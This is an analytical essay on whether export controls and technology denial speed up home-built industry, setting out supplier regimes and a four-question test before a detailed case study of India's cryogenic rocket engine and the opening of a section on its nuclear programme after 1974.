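# Technology Denial and Home-Built Industry: India, Pakistan, the Soviet Union and China

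## What technology denial is and how to tell whether it sped anything up

Technology denial is the refusal of goods, know-how or services to a state or a firm. Governments do it through export controls, sanctions or embargoes, or by pressing a foreign supplier to drop a sale. Indigenization is the replacement of a foreign product or process with one designed or made at home, wholly or in part. It is a common response to denial, but a refused buyer can also find another seller, turn to smuggling, or give up the project. Nuclear, missile and computer policy have long involved disputes over whether denial slows a rival or pushes it to make the technology itself, and since 2022 the dispute has extended to AI chips and China.

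Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a study for the US Congress, quotes J. Fred Bucy, a president of Texas Instruments, who in 1977 used "technology" to mean only the know-how needed to design and manufacture a product, and treated the product as its result. Export controls cover both, and denying one can have the opposite effect on domestic industry from denying the other. A country that cannot buy foreign computers is a captive market for its own computer makers, but they will struggle to produce any if they cannot buy the machines for making them.

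The aims of denial vary too. According to Casey, the United States has mostly controlled exports to keep goods out of particular hands, but sometimes to stop particular exporters from selling, or only to signal disapproval. Arindam Goswami, in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), written for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, adds that some denials are meant to be permanent and others only to cause a delay, perhaps to bring the target to the bargaining table. So if a policy was meant to cause a ten-year delay, it may still have succeeded even though the target had its own version after fifteen years.

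### The forms denial takes

Exporting states sometimes deny technology collectively through a supplier regime, an informal group whose members apply common restrictions. No treaty binds the members, and each decides on licences under its own law.

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the Cold War body through which the United States and its allies limited strategic exports to communist countries. It began work in January 1950. Its members kept lists of munitions, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, and allowed exceptions only by unanimous decision. CoCom had no power to enforce its controls, as the US Office of Technology Assessment noted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979).

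The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which has 48 participating governments, was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. By the group's own account, the test showed that a state could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes. The NSG published its first guidelines in 1978 and extended them to dual-use goods (civilian items with nuclear uses) in 1992. Under the guidelines, members may supply specifically nuclear items to a state outside the recognised nuclear powers only if that state has a full-scope agreement for international inspection.

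The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrain exports of missiles and rocket technology, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest category covers rockets and drones able to carry 500 kg for 300 km, including space launchers. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to these exports whatever their stated purpose, but the guidelines absolutely prohibit only the export of factories for making them.

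CoCom targeted a bloc of countries, whereas the NSG, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement target behaviour, at least on paper. Wassenaar replaced CoCom in 1996, two years after CoCom closed, and Russia was one of its 33 founders. Konark Bhandari observes in CFR's *Export Controls* (2025) that Washington has recently moved away from the country-neutral model towards acting alone or with a few allies, as in its agreement with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking tools.

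In a unilateral sanction, one government punishes or cuts off a named party without needing other governments to agree, as the United States did in 1992 to India's space agency and its Russian supplier of rocket engines. Other sellers may then step in and weaken the sanction.

Some export controls target particular buyers. The US Entity List names foreign organisations and individuals to which exporters may not send specified US-controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls dual-use exports, first published the list in 1997 to flag buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. It has since widened the grounds for listing to cover US national security and foreign policy generally. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) explain that some entries cover only certain items, though the usual policy on licence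 applications is a presumption of denial.

A listing does not by itself cover a firm's separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended it that November. The suspension now runs to January 10, 2027, according to a law firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), which ties the delay to the trade truce with China.

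The widest-reaching instrument is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods that foreigners make abroad. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under US regulations if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or has a major component that is. The rule dates from 1959. For most of the time since, according to *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, it applied only to military items and satellites. In 2020 the US government removed that limit for certain Entity List companies, so ordinary consumer goods can count. BIS took action against the disk-drive maker Seagate over hard drives sold to the Chinese firm Huawei because the machines that had coated the disks were derived from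 US technology.

That legal history matters for the acceleration question because a rule of this kind has two effects. It closes off third-country suppliers, which strengthens the denial, and it gives foreign manufacturers a reason to remove US technology from their plants. The US controls of October 2022 on AI chips for China use several of these instruments at once.

### The weak claim and the strong claim

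The claim that denial backfires can mean that the target ends up building its own technology or, more strongly, that it becomes capable sooner than it would have by buying. Evidence for the weaker claim is easy to find, but it doesn't establish the stronger one. In his account of India's nuclear fuel cycle, Goswami credits denial with building India's strength, but he also writes that India mastered the cycle with "huge costs and delays" that outside help would have reduced. His account supports the weaker claim but, without more evidence, not the stronger one.

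"Capable" can also mean two different things. A target has access when it can use a technology, whoever made it. It has self-supply when it can make the technology itself, in the quantity and quality it needs. Denial can delay access and speed up self-supply, so each needs its own date.

Suppose a state orders a machine for delivery in year 2 and the seller's government blocks the sale. The state gets a rough version of its own working in year 8, and by year 12 it makes all it needs. If the sale had gone through, the state would have had the machine in year 2 and, content with imports, would not have made all it needed until year 20. Denial has then delayed access by six years and brought forward self-supply by eight. An official in the denying state can correctly cite the delay even while a minister in the target state correctly cites the earlier self-supply.

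The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the blocked sale would have come with drawings and training, the buyer might have reached self-supply by year 9, in which case the denial delayed self-supply by three years as well as delaying access. If another country sells an equivalent machine in year 3, the buyer gets access one year late and has much less reason to build its own. A buyer can also have access without ownership. For example, a firm that cannot import AI chips may still be able to rent them in a data centre abroad.

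Which date matters more depends on what the denying state fears. A government that wants a few years' lead in a weapon, or in AI, should care mostly about access, while one that fears a permanent commercial rival should care about self-supply. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, published in Tech Policy Press, concedes that the chip controls have delayed projects and forced Chinese companies to accept worse hardware, but argues that this will not have been worth it if a self-sustaining Chinese industry results. Data on China's current chip shortage cannot refute that claim about self-supply, and a count of Chinese-made chips is little evidence of how much total processing capacity China has lost.

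Self-supply is also easy to date too early. A state that has a working prototype but still imports most of what it uses has not reached self-supply. The term "home-built" also covers a wide range. At one end is the assembly of foreign parts, which can leave a country importing more than before. Bhandari notes that India's schemes to boost local manufacturing have also raised its imports from China, because much of the new activity is assembly. Further along, a state may design a product and have a foreign plant make it, or make it at home on imported machines. Joint development sits somewhere in the middle. Chaurasiya and Yadav (2024), in *India's Membership to the Missile Technology Control Regime*, treat the BrahMos missile, a joint venture with Russia, as a success for Indian self-reliance. At the far end, a state makes every component, and perhaps the tools as well. Very few products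 anywhere meet that standard, so it is usually more useful to ask which foreign inputs remain and whether someone could cut them off.

### Four checks

To get from "the target built its own" to "denial made it faster", one needs answers to four questions:

- What programme existed before the denial?
- What had foreign suppliers already transferred?
- Who else could still supply?
- What would have happened without the denial (the counterfactual)?

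Officials who run controls have long tried to predict what a historian has to reconstruct afterwards. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 chapter describes how US officials reviewing the CoCom lists compared manufacturing capability and availability in allied, neutral and communist countries, and asked how easily a target could substitute for an item or reverse-engineer it.

Denial cannot have created a programme that was already running, which is the main reply to the argument that controls on China backfired. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, points out that Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and wrote semiconductor self-sufficiency into its industrial plans from 2015, years before the 2022 controls. But denial may still have changed the programme's budget, urgency or customers, so the evidence to look for is a change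 in its pace after the denial began.

Dates can also mislead in the other direction, because states act on denials they expect. *Sovereign by necessity*, a 2026 paper on AI export controls, argues from the history of satellites that the mere possibility of denial led both allies and rivals to build alternatives. If that is right, a programme that began before a formal ban may still be a response to the threat of one, which makes the years before the ban a less reliable baseline. FDD itself describes the 2014 fund as meant to reduce dependence on imports.

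Earlier transfers matter because a home-built product may rest on foreign drawings, training or equipment that arrived before the denial. India's 1974 device, which led to the NSG, used plutonium made in a Canadian-supplied reactor with American heavy water. If a supplier had already transferred a great deal, rapid progress after the denial may reflect that help more than the target's response to losing it. The target may also find it hard to improve what it built from an old transfer once the supplier's engineers have gone.

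Other suppliers affect access most directly. Casey recounts that in 1969 Congress began requiring the President to consider whether a good was available elsewhere before controlling it. CoCom had the same problem with Sweden and Switzerland, which stayed outside it and could make some of the listed products. Sometimes no supplier is needed. US restrictions on exporting strong encryption collapsed in the 1990s, largely because any competent programmer could write the code.

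Goswami builds this into a framework with four factors: how much of the supply chain the denying states control, how far other suppliers cooperate, how strong the target's own research is, and whether it has alternative partners. Denial works best, he argues, when control and cooperation are both high and the target has neither research nor partners. That seems right, but he assigned countries to the categories already knowing their outcomes, so the fit is weak evidence. His example of complete success is Iraq's nuclear effort in the 1980s, yet that effort ended only after military intervention, and the NSG wrote its 1992 dual-use rules because existing controls had not prevented a clandestine weapons programme.

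The counterfactual is the hardest of the four to establish because nobody can observe it, and the other three mostly help narrow it down. Evidence for it includes the target's own schedule from before the denial, its progress in similar technologies that nobody refused it, and what its firms bought when they had a free choice. The alternative to denial isn't always free trade, since a seller might have raised the price or withheld the best version. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, warns against drawing conclusions from anecdotes, because the outcome depends on the global market, the complexity of the technology, the target's starting level, and how the controls are designed and enforced.

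Even a carefully stated counterfactual can support opposite conclusions depending on what one measures. In American Affairs, a US policy journal, one analyst argues that without the controls Chinese chip factories would have remained reluctant to use inferior Chinese tools. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* estimates that without them SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have acquired at least one of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Both could be true, because the same policy may have sped up Chinese toolmaking while slowing Chinese chipmaking. A single verdict on the whole semiconductor industry would obscure both effects.

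### Why the record favours successes

Selection bias arises when the cases people examine differ systematically from the cases that occurred. Suppose suppliers refuse a technology to twenty states. Four build it, six find another seller and ten drop the idea. A history of home-built substitutes, written from the rockets and computers that exist, will include only the four successes, even though one state in five built the technology. Goswami notes that states with little research capacity and few partners sometimes abandon an ambition. Museums and memoirs rarely cover such decisions. Projects that were funded for a decade and then stopped are almost as hard to find. The familiar cases of India, Pakistan, the Soviet Union and China all involve states that built something, so they can show how denial and indigenization interact, but not how often denial works.

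The surviving accounts come largely from people with a stake in them. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told China's leader, Xi Jinping, in February 2025 that his earlier worries about domestic production of advanced chips had eased. He may well have believed it, but his firm also benefits when Beijing and Chinese customers believe it. Foreign companies that lose sales to export controls have a reason to repeat the same story, because it is an argument for lifting the controls. The officials who imposed the controls and the agencies that enforce them have the opposite incentive. The NSG, for instance, summarizes its record by saying that its guidelines have strengthened non-proliferation and helped legitimate nuclear trade, and it mentions no drawbacks.

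A government that expects tighter controls if it appears to be catching up has a reason to understate what it can make, and one that wants the controls lifted has a reason to exaggerate it. Production in quantity, purchases by customers who were free to buy elsewhere, and continued imports of an item the state says it no longer needs are safer evidence than official claims because they are harder to fake.

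## India's cryogenic rocket engine

In June 2026 V. Narayanan, the chairman of the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), thanked the countries that had refused India cryogenic rocket technology. Speaking in Bengaluru, he said India had since developed three cryogenic propulsion systems, according to Telangana Today's *ISRO chief says India overcame Cryogenic technology denial* (2026). The refusal he was referring to culminated in 1992 and 1993, when the United States pressed Russia to cancel the transfer of engine technology that ISRO had bought from the Soviet Union. ISRO successfully flew its own version of that engine in January 2014. The weak claim about denial therefore holds here, but the strong claim, that India acquired the technology sooner than it would have by buying it, is much harder to defend.

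### What the engine does and why it is hard

A cryogenic engine burns propellants, usually hydrogen and oxygen, that are gases at ordinary temperatures but that the rocket carries as very cold liquids. A semi-cryogenic engine burns kerosene with liquid oxygen. Hydrogen gives a higher specific impulse, the standard measure of engine efficiency, which is roughly the number of seconds for which one kilogram of propellant can supply one kilogram of thrust. ISRO's larger hydrogen engine, the CE-20, is designed for 443 seconds, against 335 for the kerosene engine that ISRO is developing now. The difference matters most in a rocket's top stage, because the lower stages have to lift everything in it.

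Oxygen liquefies at -183°C and hydrogen at -253°C. According to ISRO's *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage*, turbopumps in the Indian engine spin at around 40,000 revolutions per minute to feed these liquids to the combustion chamber. The chamber would overheat without cooling, so builders run one of the propellants through narrow channels in its wall. They can make the channels by vacuum brazing, which joins metal parts in a furnace, or by electroforming, which builds up thin layers of metal with an electric current. The Soviet engine used brazing, while ISRO had been working with an Indian laboratory on electroforming.

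Hot gas spins the turbines that drive the pumps. In a gas-generator engine, a small side burner makes this gas, which is discarded after it leaves the turbines. In a staged-combustion engine, the gas flows on into the main chamber and burns there. This wastes less propellant, but the parts depend on each other so closely that they are hard to test separately. ISRO's own designs used gas generators, so it took on the harder type when it bought the Soviet engine, which used staged combustion.

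### Before the denial

ISRO began work on a cryogenic engine in 1971, twenty years before it signed its deal with the Soviet Union, according to a 2014 history in Frontline, an Indian news magazine. Vasant Gowarikar, whose main job was solid propellants, led a team of seven and planned a semi-cryogenic engine of 60 tonnes' thrust as a first step towards a hydrogen one. Vikram Sarabhai, the founder of India's space programme, approved the project and died soon afterwards. The team built a rather primitive 500-kilogram engine. In 1974 ISRO moved the project to its liquid propulsion division and ended the work.

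By then ISRO was busy working with France on the French Viking engine. About 35 of its engineers put in 100 man-years, and ISRO got the technology for what became its own Vikas engine. Towards the end of those negotiations the French manufacturer also offered its HM-7 hydrogen engine for Rs 1 crore (ten million rupees). ISRO declined, apparently because it wanted to keep its people on the Vikas and on its new launcher, the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV). Two former ISRO officials, P.V. Manoranjan Rao and P. Radhakrishnan, tell this story in their history of Indian rocketry and plainly find the decision baffling. ISRO also passed over a committee's proposal in the late 1970s to cluster four small kerosene engines, which would have given it practice with cryogenic liquids.

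By 1982 ISRO needed a cryogenic engine to launch its communications satellites, which weighed about two tonnes and had to go to geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up. Even later versions of the PSLV could send only about half that weight toward that orbit. The simplest solution was to replace the PSLV's top two stages with a single cryogenic one. Satish Dhawan, ISRO's chairman, set up a study team that December. A year later the team produced a 15-volume report recommending an engine of 10 tonnes' thrust, with a one-tonne model to learn on. The first money for the model arrived only in 1986, and ISRO fired early versions of it in 1987 and 1988.

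At about that point ISRO decided to import the technology instead. Based on other countries' experience, it estimated that developing the engine from scratch would take about 15 years and that buying the technology would cut this to six. Japan apparently refused to supply its engine, and talks over an American one, the RL-10, failed. France now wanted Rs 1,000 crore for the HM-7, a thousand times the earlier price, and limits on its commercial use. ISRO was still inclined to accept, but the Finance Ministry would not pay.

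India had a cryogenic programme before the denial, but it was small and late, and ISRO had put it behind other work several times. The early refusals did not speed it up, and ISRO responded by looking for another seller.

### The contract and the sanctions

In November 1990 the Indian government approved the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV) at a cost of Rs 756 crore. The plan included an Indian-designed engine of 12 tonnes' thrust, the C12, and a first launch in 1995–96. Two months later ISRO signed a Rs 235 crore contract (about $128 million) with Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency. The contract covered two flight-ready stages and the technology to make more, with an option on three further stages. The engine, the KVD-1, gave 7.5 tonnes of thrust and came from the Soviet lunar programme of the 1960s. ISRO meant to fly the Soviet stages first and then switch to identical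 ones made in India.

The sale fell within the strictest category of the MTCR, the supplier regime for missile and rocket technology. That category covers rocket stages and liquid-fuel engines with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1,100 kilonewton-seconds or more. ISRO's later copy of the stage produces 73.55 kilonewtons for 720 seconds, or about 53,000 kilonewton-seconds, which is 48 times the limit. The Indian magazines Frontline and The Week both put the excess at about fifty-fold.

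Neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged to the regime, so neither was breaking a promise. But in November 1990 the United States had amended its law to require sanctions on foreign organisations that traded in such items. S. Chandrashekhar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, later told the journalist Gopal Raj that he had thought sanctions were inevitable and had expected the Soviet Union, in the state it was in, to give way. By his account, nobody at ISRO would listen.

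On 11 May 1992 the US State Department announced a two-year ban on US-licensed exports to ISRO and Glavkosmos, imports from them and US government contracts with them (*US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups*, 1992). It offered to consider a waiver if they ended the deal. Russia, which had inherited the contract when the Soviet Union broke up, resisted for another year.

Russia probably gave in because of the money. In talks that began in April 1993, Washington offered it a four-year, $400 million contract for goods and services for the International Space Station. It also offered to let Russia launch nine geostationary satellites by 2000, at prices within 7.5 per cent of what Western agencies charged. On 16 July a Russian official told the Indian ambassador in Moscow that unforeseen circumstances prevented Glavkosmos from handing over the technology and production equipment.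 Russia suspended its contract with India that October, and also committed itself to the MTCR guidelines.

ISRO could have cancelled but agreed to new terms. It would get two more flight stages and two ground mock-ups instead of the technology, at the same price. ISRO later bought three further stages at $3 million each, bringing the total to seven. At that price the two extra flight stages were worth about $6 million, which was poor compensation for losing the technology, the main item in a $128 million contract, though the original price must also have covered adapting the stage to an Indian rocket. A switch from rupee to dollar payment then nearly doubled the bill in rupees. By August 2010 ISRO had spent Rs 392 crore of an expected Rs 400 crore on the seven stages, according to *Import of Cryogenic Engines* (2010), a minister's written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament.

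### Missiles or markets?

Indian writers have long doubted that the United States was really worried about missiles. No country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine, and such an engine would be unsuitable for a weapon that must stand ready to fire. The Space Review's *Is ISRO's "cryogenic curse" finally over?* concludes from this that the American motive was geopolitical and perhaps commercial.

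That inference is a bit quick, because the stated worry was never that India would put this particular engine on a missile. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher argued that rocket technology is nearly identical whatever its purpose, so controls had to rest on the technology itself (Scherr 1992, *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*). Frontline, citing the US Office of Technology Assessment, also reports that Washington cared more about the know-how than the engines, and explains that skill in joining rocket stages is useful for long-range missiles. The worry had a precedent in the Agni ballistic missile, which India tested in 1989. *Delayed Technology Transfer to Developing Countries in Strategic Sectors*, by Prasad, Jishnu and Kumar, cites a US study which found that significant parts of both the Agni and India's first satellite launcher came from technology imported in the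 1960s and 1970s, mainly from the United States and West Germany.

The settlement fits the security explanation reasonably well, since Washington allowed the sale of finished stages but blocked the transfer of drawings and production equipment. It also fits a commercial explanation, because a country that can only buy seven stages will not compete for long in the launch market. But if the aim was to protect American launch companies, admitting Russia, a far stronger competitor than India, to the same market as part of the bargain was odd. The quota of nine satellites and the price floor show that Washington cared about competition. The non-proliferation law probably triggered the sanctions, while commercial interests shaped what the United States was willing to offer Russia.

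Prasad and colleagues also argue that the engines were exempt from the strictest MTCR category because they were part of a rocket stage. This argument looks weak, because the category also lists complete stages. Their point about politics is better. Once the United States wanted India as a partner against China, it sponsored India's entry to the MTCR in 2016.

### How much of the Indian engine was Russian

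The Indian government approved the Cryogenic Upper Stage project in April 1994 to develop a stage with the same specifications, configuration and interfaces as the Russian one, so that the GSLV could keep flying once the imported stages ran out. Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) describes the resulting engine, now called the CE-7.5, as "modelled entirely on the Russian engine".

ISRO's changes included new pressure regulation and igniters, according to S. Ramakrishnan, a former director of its Liquid Propulsion Systems Centre. Ground tests showed that the engine could deliver 27 per cent more thrust than the Russian version. But ISRO kept the basic layout of one fixed main engine with two small steering engines.

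India had already received a good deal of Russian help when the transfer stopped. U.R. Rao, ISRO's chairman in 1993, told reporters that some data, drawings and information had arrived. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that an ISRO scientist made the same claim that September, but also reported a minister's assurance to parliament that Russia would sell the engines without the technology. Narayanan was on the team that went to Russia to obtain the technology, according to ETV Bharat's *Russia Helped India When Other Countries Refused To Share Space Technology* (2026). It is unclear how complete the drawings were.

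Foreign help also continued after the denial. By 1996 ISRO had bought the special materials for the engine and stage from Russia, and Indian suppliers later learned to make them. Glavkosmos built the propellant-filling plant at the launch site under a separate contract. The complete stage was tested at Russian facilities, using ISRO's control electronics, because ISRO's own test site was not ready. The German firm Linde supplied a larger liquid-hydrogen plant. The revised deal required ISRO to develop the stage's control systems itself, which Ramakrishnan counts as valuable experience.

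ISRO did not know how to manufacture the engine. It imported a large brazing apparatus, installed it at the Godrej company in Mumbai, and took a long time to get the process right. Prasad and colleagues ask whether the Russian technology suited India at all, given how hard ISRO found it to reproduce.

Testing was slow and sometimes destructive. In June 1993 a valve failure caused a hydrogen explosion in the first fully cryogenic test of the one-tonne model. The first full-size Indian engine caught fire 13.7 seconds into its test in February 2000 and was a total loss. The next engine did not complete a successful test until February 2002, after nine tests and several redesigns. In November 2007 ISRO fired the complete stage on the ground for its full flight time of 720 seconds.

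The stage first flew on 15 April 2010. The engine lit, but a hydrogen pump malfunctioned and the rocket failed. A fuel leak in the second stage stopped the countdown for the next attempt in August 2013. On 5 January 2014 the cryogenic stage worked and put a 1,980 kg satellite into orbit. By then ISRO had run nearly 40 firings on seven main engines, for a total of about 8,000 seconds.

In the meantime, ISRO had flown six imported stages between April 2001 and December 2010. Frontline counts two successes in the six launches, and blames two of the failures on the Russian engine or stage and two on ISRO's own strap-on boosters. Prasad and colleagues count only two outright failures, in 2006 and 2010, and call the first flight a partial success because its satellite ended up in too low an orbit. The two counts seem to differ mostly in how they label flights that fell short. Buying finished stages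 did not guarantee a reliable rocket, but the launches gave ISRO flight data that it used in its own stage. The seventh Russian stage was still unused in 2014, and ISRO's chairman at the time suggested that it might be used for training.

### Counting the years

Technology denial delayed India's cryogenic stage by less than 17 years. ISRO's estimate of six years from January 1991 implied a date of early 1997, and the Indian stage first worked in flight in January 2014. That 17-year gap overstates the delay because almost every forecast ISRO made in this period was too optimistic.

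| Route to an Indian-made stage | Starting point | Forecast or result |
|---|---|---|
| Home development from scratch, ISRO's 15-year estimate | about 1988 | about 2003 |
| Home-designed C12 in the approved GSLV plan | November 1990 | launch in 1995–96 |
| Transfer of the Soviet technology, six-year estimate | January 1991 | 1997 |
| Copying from partial drawings, Rao's public forecast | 1993 | 1997 |
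| Copying from partial drawings, ISRO scientists in private | 1993 | 2003 at the earliest |
| What happened | April 1994 | failure in 2010, success in 2014 |

The six-year estimate for the transfer was optimistic, but it would have had to be far too low for the denial to have caused no delay. ISRO had expected working from scratch to take 15 years. It took almost 20 from 1994, even with Russian drawings, Russian materials and finished stages to study, so that estimate was at least a third too low. If the transfer had taken a third longer than estimated, it would have finished in 1999. Taking twice as long would have moved the date to 2003, and three times as long to 2009. For the denial to have caused no delay, the transfer would have had to take 23 years with Russian engineers helping, which is longer than India needed without most of that help.

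The program would probably have slipped whatever Washington did. The Soviet Union collapsed within a year of the signing, Glavkosmos was late even with the finished stages, and ISRO's test facilities were behind schedule for reasons unrelated to the sanctions. Without the denial, India would probably have had its own stage between 2000 and 2005, which suggests that the denial delayed it by roughly nine to fourteen years. This is a guess, but it is hard to find assumptions under which the denial caused no delay.

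If every supplier had clearly refused India in 1988, ISRO would presumably have carried on with the C12. Ramakrishnan told Frontline that ISRO abandoned that engine once it had signed with the Russians, although it fired a C12 thrust chamber twice in 1998 and ran pump tests in 2000. Fifteen years from 1988, with the same one-third overrun, comes to 2008, six years earlier than the actual result, though this relies on an estimate that ISRO never tested. India may therefore have got the worst outcome, because the denial came after ISRO had signed a contract and switched to a harder design. Frontline's closing question was whether the route "via Moscow" had been the best one.

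All of these dates concern India's ability to build its own engines. The effect on its access to engines was much smaller, because the United States blocked the transfer of know-how but let the hardware through. Russia still delivered engines, and India flew the first one in 2001. The original contract may not have led to a much earlier GSLV launch. Down To Earth's *Cosmic advances* (1995) reported that in August 1995, after the renegotiation, ISRO was still planning the first launch for 1996–97 and was only just testing the rocket's strap-on engines.

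Under the 1991 contract, ISRO already planned to replace the Soviet stage with an Indian copy, so the denial did not give it a new motive, but it did add urgency. According to Frontline, uncertainty over the Russian deal revived the home programme, which had been running slowly. Flight International reported in 1995 that India was speeding up work on the GSLV and its own engine, and that almost half of a $330 million annual space budget was going to the GSLV. The faster pace after the denial was not enough to make up for what ISRO had lost.

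### Did the struggle leave a lasting skill?

A better version of Narayanan's claim is that the struggle taught ISRO things that a transfer would not have. The main evidence is the CE-20, the 20-tonne hydrogen engine that ISRO designed for its largest rocket, the LVM3 (formerly the GSLV Mark III). According to The Space Review, the CE-20 had three successes by July 2019, when the LVM3 sent Chandrayaan-2 to the Moon on its first operational mission. The LVM3 also launched Chandrayaan-3, which landed on the Moon in 2023. ISRO has since raised the engine's thrust, and on 9 September 2026 it acceptance-tested an engine for an upcoming flight at 220 kilonewtons, as reported in ETV Bharat's *ISRO Successfully Tests CE20 Cryogenic Engine At Uprated 220 kN Thrust* (2026).

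ISRO's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) describes two tests in which the CE-20 started in a vacuum without its usual start-up system, perhaps a world first for an engine of its type. These tests show that ISRO understands its engine. ISRO has also chosen the CE-20 for the top stage of its next-generation launcher.

The smaller CE-7.5 has a more mixed record. A GSLV failed in August 2021 when its cryogenic stage did not ignite. The GSLV then launched the joint US-Indian radar satellite NISAR in July 2025 and flew again in September and October 2026. The September flight carried 2,367 kg, close to the 2.5 tonnes ISRO promised in 1991 and up from 1,540 kg on the first GSLV, which used a Russian stage.

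It is unclear how much of this skill came from the denial. The CE-20's gas-generator cycle goes back to the small engine and the C12, which ISRO began designing before it signed with the Soviet Union. Ramakrishnan explains that ISRO chose the cycle because it could test the parts separately and so develop the engine faster. ISRO brazes the thrust chamber, a method taken from the Russian engine, and dropped the electroforming method it had developed itself. Because of the denial, ISRO spent years making its copy of the Russian engine work, including its own igniters, pumps and alloys, and that experience surely helped. But under the original contract, ISRO engineers would also have had to make the engine in India, with Russian specialists to consult.

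The Vikas engine is the obvious comparison, because France transferred that technology willingly. ISRO has kept developing the engine, which suggests that the transfer didn't create lasting dependence. ISRO calls the Vikas its workhorse, and in the past two years has been restarting and throttling it on the test stand as a step towards rockets that land vertically. Gopal Raj complained that an "import culture" in ISRO's liquid propulsion group led it to buy the cryogenic engine as well. That is a fair criticism of how ISRO chose its projects, but it doesn't show that ISRO failed to master what it bought.

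Narayanan's account varies with the audience. In November 2026 he told the Russian state broadcaster RT that the knowledge gained from the purchased Russian stages had "certainly" helped India considerably (*Председатель ISRO рассказал о помощи России в области криогенных технологий*, 2026). Both statements suit their audiences and do not strictly contradict each other, but the one about the stages has more documentary support.

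### The SE2000 and the return to Moscow

In December 2025 an Indian minister told parliament that the country had achieved self-reliance in space transport and could put 4.2 tonnes into the transfer orbit for geostationary satellites, according to Bizz Buzz's *Self-reliance in space transportation systems* (2025). A year earlier ISRO's commercial arm had launched a 4.7-tonne communications satellite from Florida, so India's self-reliance does not extend to its heaviest satellites.

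ISRO's remedy is the SE2000, a kerosene engine of the kind Gowarikar proposed in 1971. It is designed to produce 2,000 kilonewtons of thrust, or about 200 tonnes, and will power a new core stage for the LVM3. With an improved cryogenic stage on top, the new core should raise the rocket's payload from four tonnes to five. The engine uses a difficult form of staged combustion, with a chamber pressure of 180 bar (Indian Defense News, *ISRO-Roscosmos Semi-Cryogenic Engine Deal Draft Contract Is Currently Under Approval Process*, 2026). Progress has been slow. In 2019 The Space Review expected a first test by December 2020, but ISRO did not successfully fire the engine's power head until March 2025.

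The power head is everything in the engine except the thrust chamber: the pumps, the burner that drives them, and the start-up and control systems. ISRO ran it at 47 and 60 per cent of full level, then at 88 per cent on 24 June 2026, which it said gave "sufficient confidence" to go higher (Shanker, *Isro conducts successful test of semi-cryogenic engine power head*, 2026). On 5 September it reached 100 per cent for five seconds in a 35-second firing (Indian Defense News, *ISRO Successfully Conducts Hot Test of Semi-Cryogenic Engine Power Head Test Article*, 2026). The 200 tonnes of thrust reported in headlines must describe the level at which the pumps and burner were running, because the article cannot produce anything like that thrust without a thrust chamber. According to its latest annual report, ISRO was still making the parts for the first complete engine, and a flight is probably years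 away.

Meanwhile ISRO has been talking to Russia about buying semi-cryogenic engines. According to its annual report, officials went to Moscow for technical discussions on delivery with Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, and "the draft contract is currently under the approval process". A parliamentary committee noted that ISRO had funds in 2026–27 for a "procured" engine to speed up the LVM3's improvement, as Indian Defense News' *Indian Officials Hold Talks In Moscow For Semi-Cryogenic Rocket Engine Purchase* (2026) reports. Neither document names the engine, but press reports since 2023 have pointed to the RD-191, which powers Russia's Angara rockets.

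ISRO's reasoning is much the same as in the late 1980s: the home-built engine will take years and the imported one would be quicker. A Russian engine in the SE2000's class would be at least as sensitive on paper as the one that brought sanctions in 1992, because an engine of that thrust passes the MTCR's impulse limit after about half a second of burning. But the politics are very different now that India and Russia are both MTCR members. The revived import plan also counts somewhat against the idea that denial ended ISRO's interest in buying engines abroad, although this time ISRO has kept developing its own engine during the talks instead of dropping it.

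As far as the public record shows, nobody has signed a contract. The latest official Indian statement is the draft contract in the annual report, published in spring 2026. In September Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, listed his agency's current work with India for Russian television. He named spacesuits, seats, windows, satellite images and a Venus mission, but not engines (Казаков 2026, *Баканов рассказал о совместном проекте с Индией по изучению Венеры*). *«Роскосмос» предложил зарубежным странам отечественные ракетные двигатели* (2026), a Russian news item, reports that in mid-November he was still offering Russian engines and local production to foreign governments in general. It describes the RD-191 among other models and does not mention an Indian order.

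## India's nuclear reactors and fuel after the 1974 test

Because of its nuclear test in May 1974, India lost the support of its power reactors' two main foreign suppliers, Canada and the United States. Other suppliers later tightened their rules, and for most of the next 34 years India could import very little nuclear technology or fuel. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), formed after the test, exempted India from its main restriction. Denial rarely ends so clearly, so the reactors' output before and after 2008 is better evidence of the harm denial did than anything available for the cryogenic engine.

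### What India had imported by 1974

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, which few countries could make in the 1960s. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, but each one needs a couple of hundred tonnes of heavy water (in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen) to slow neutrons and carry away heat.

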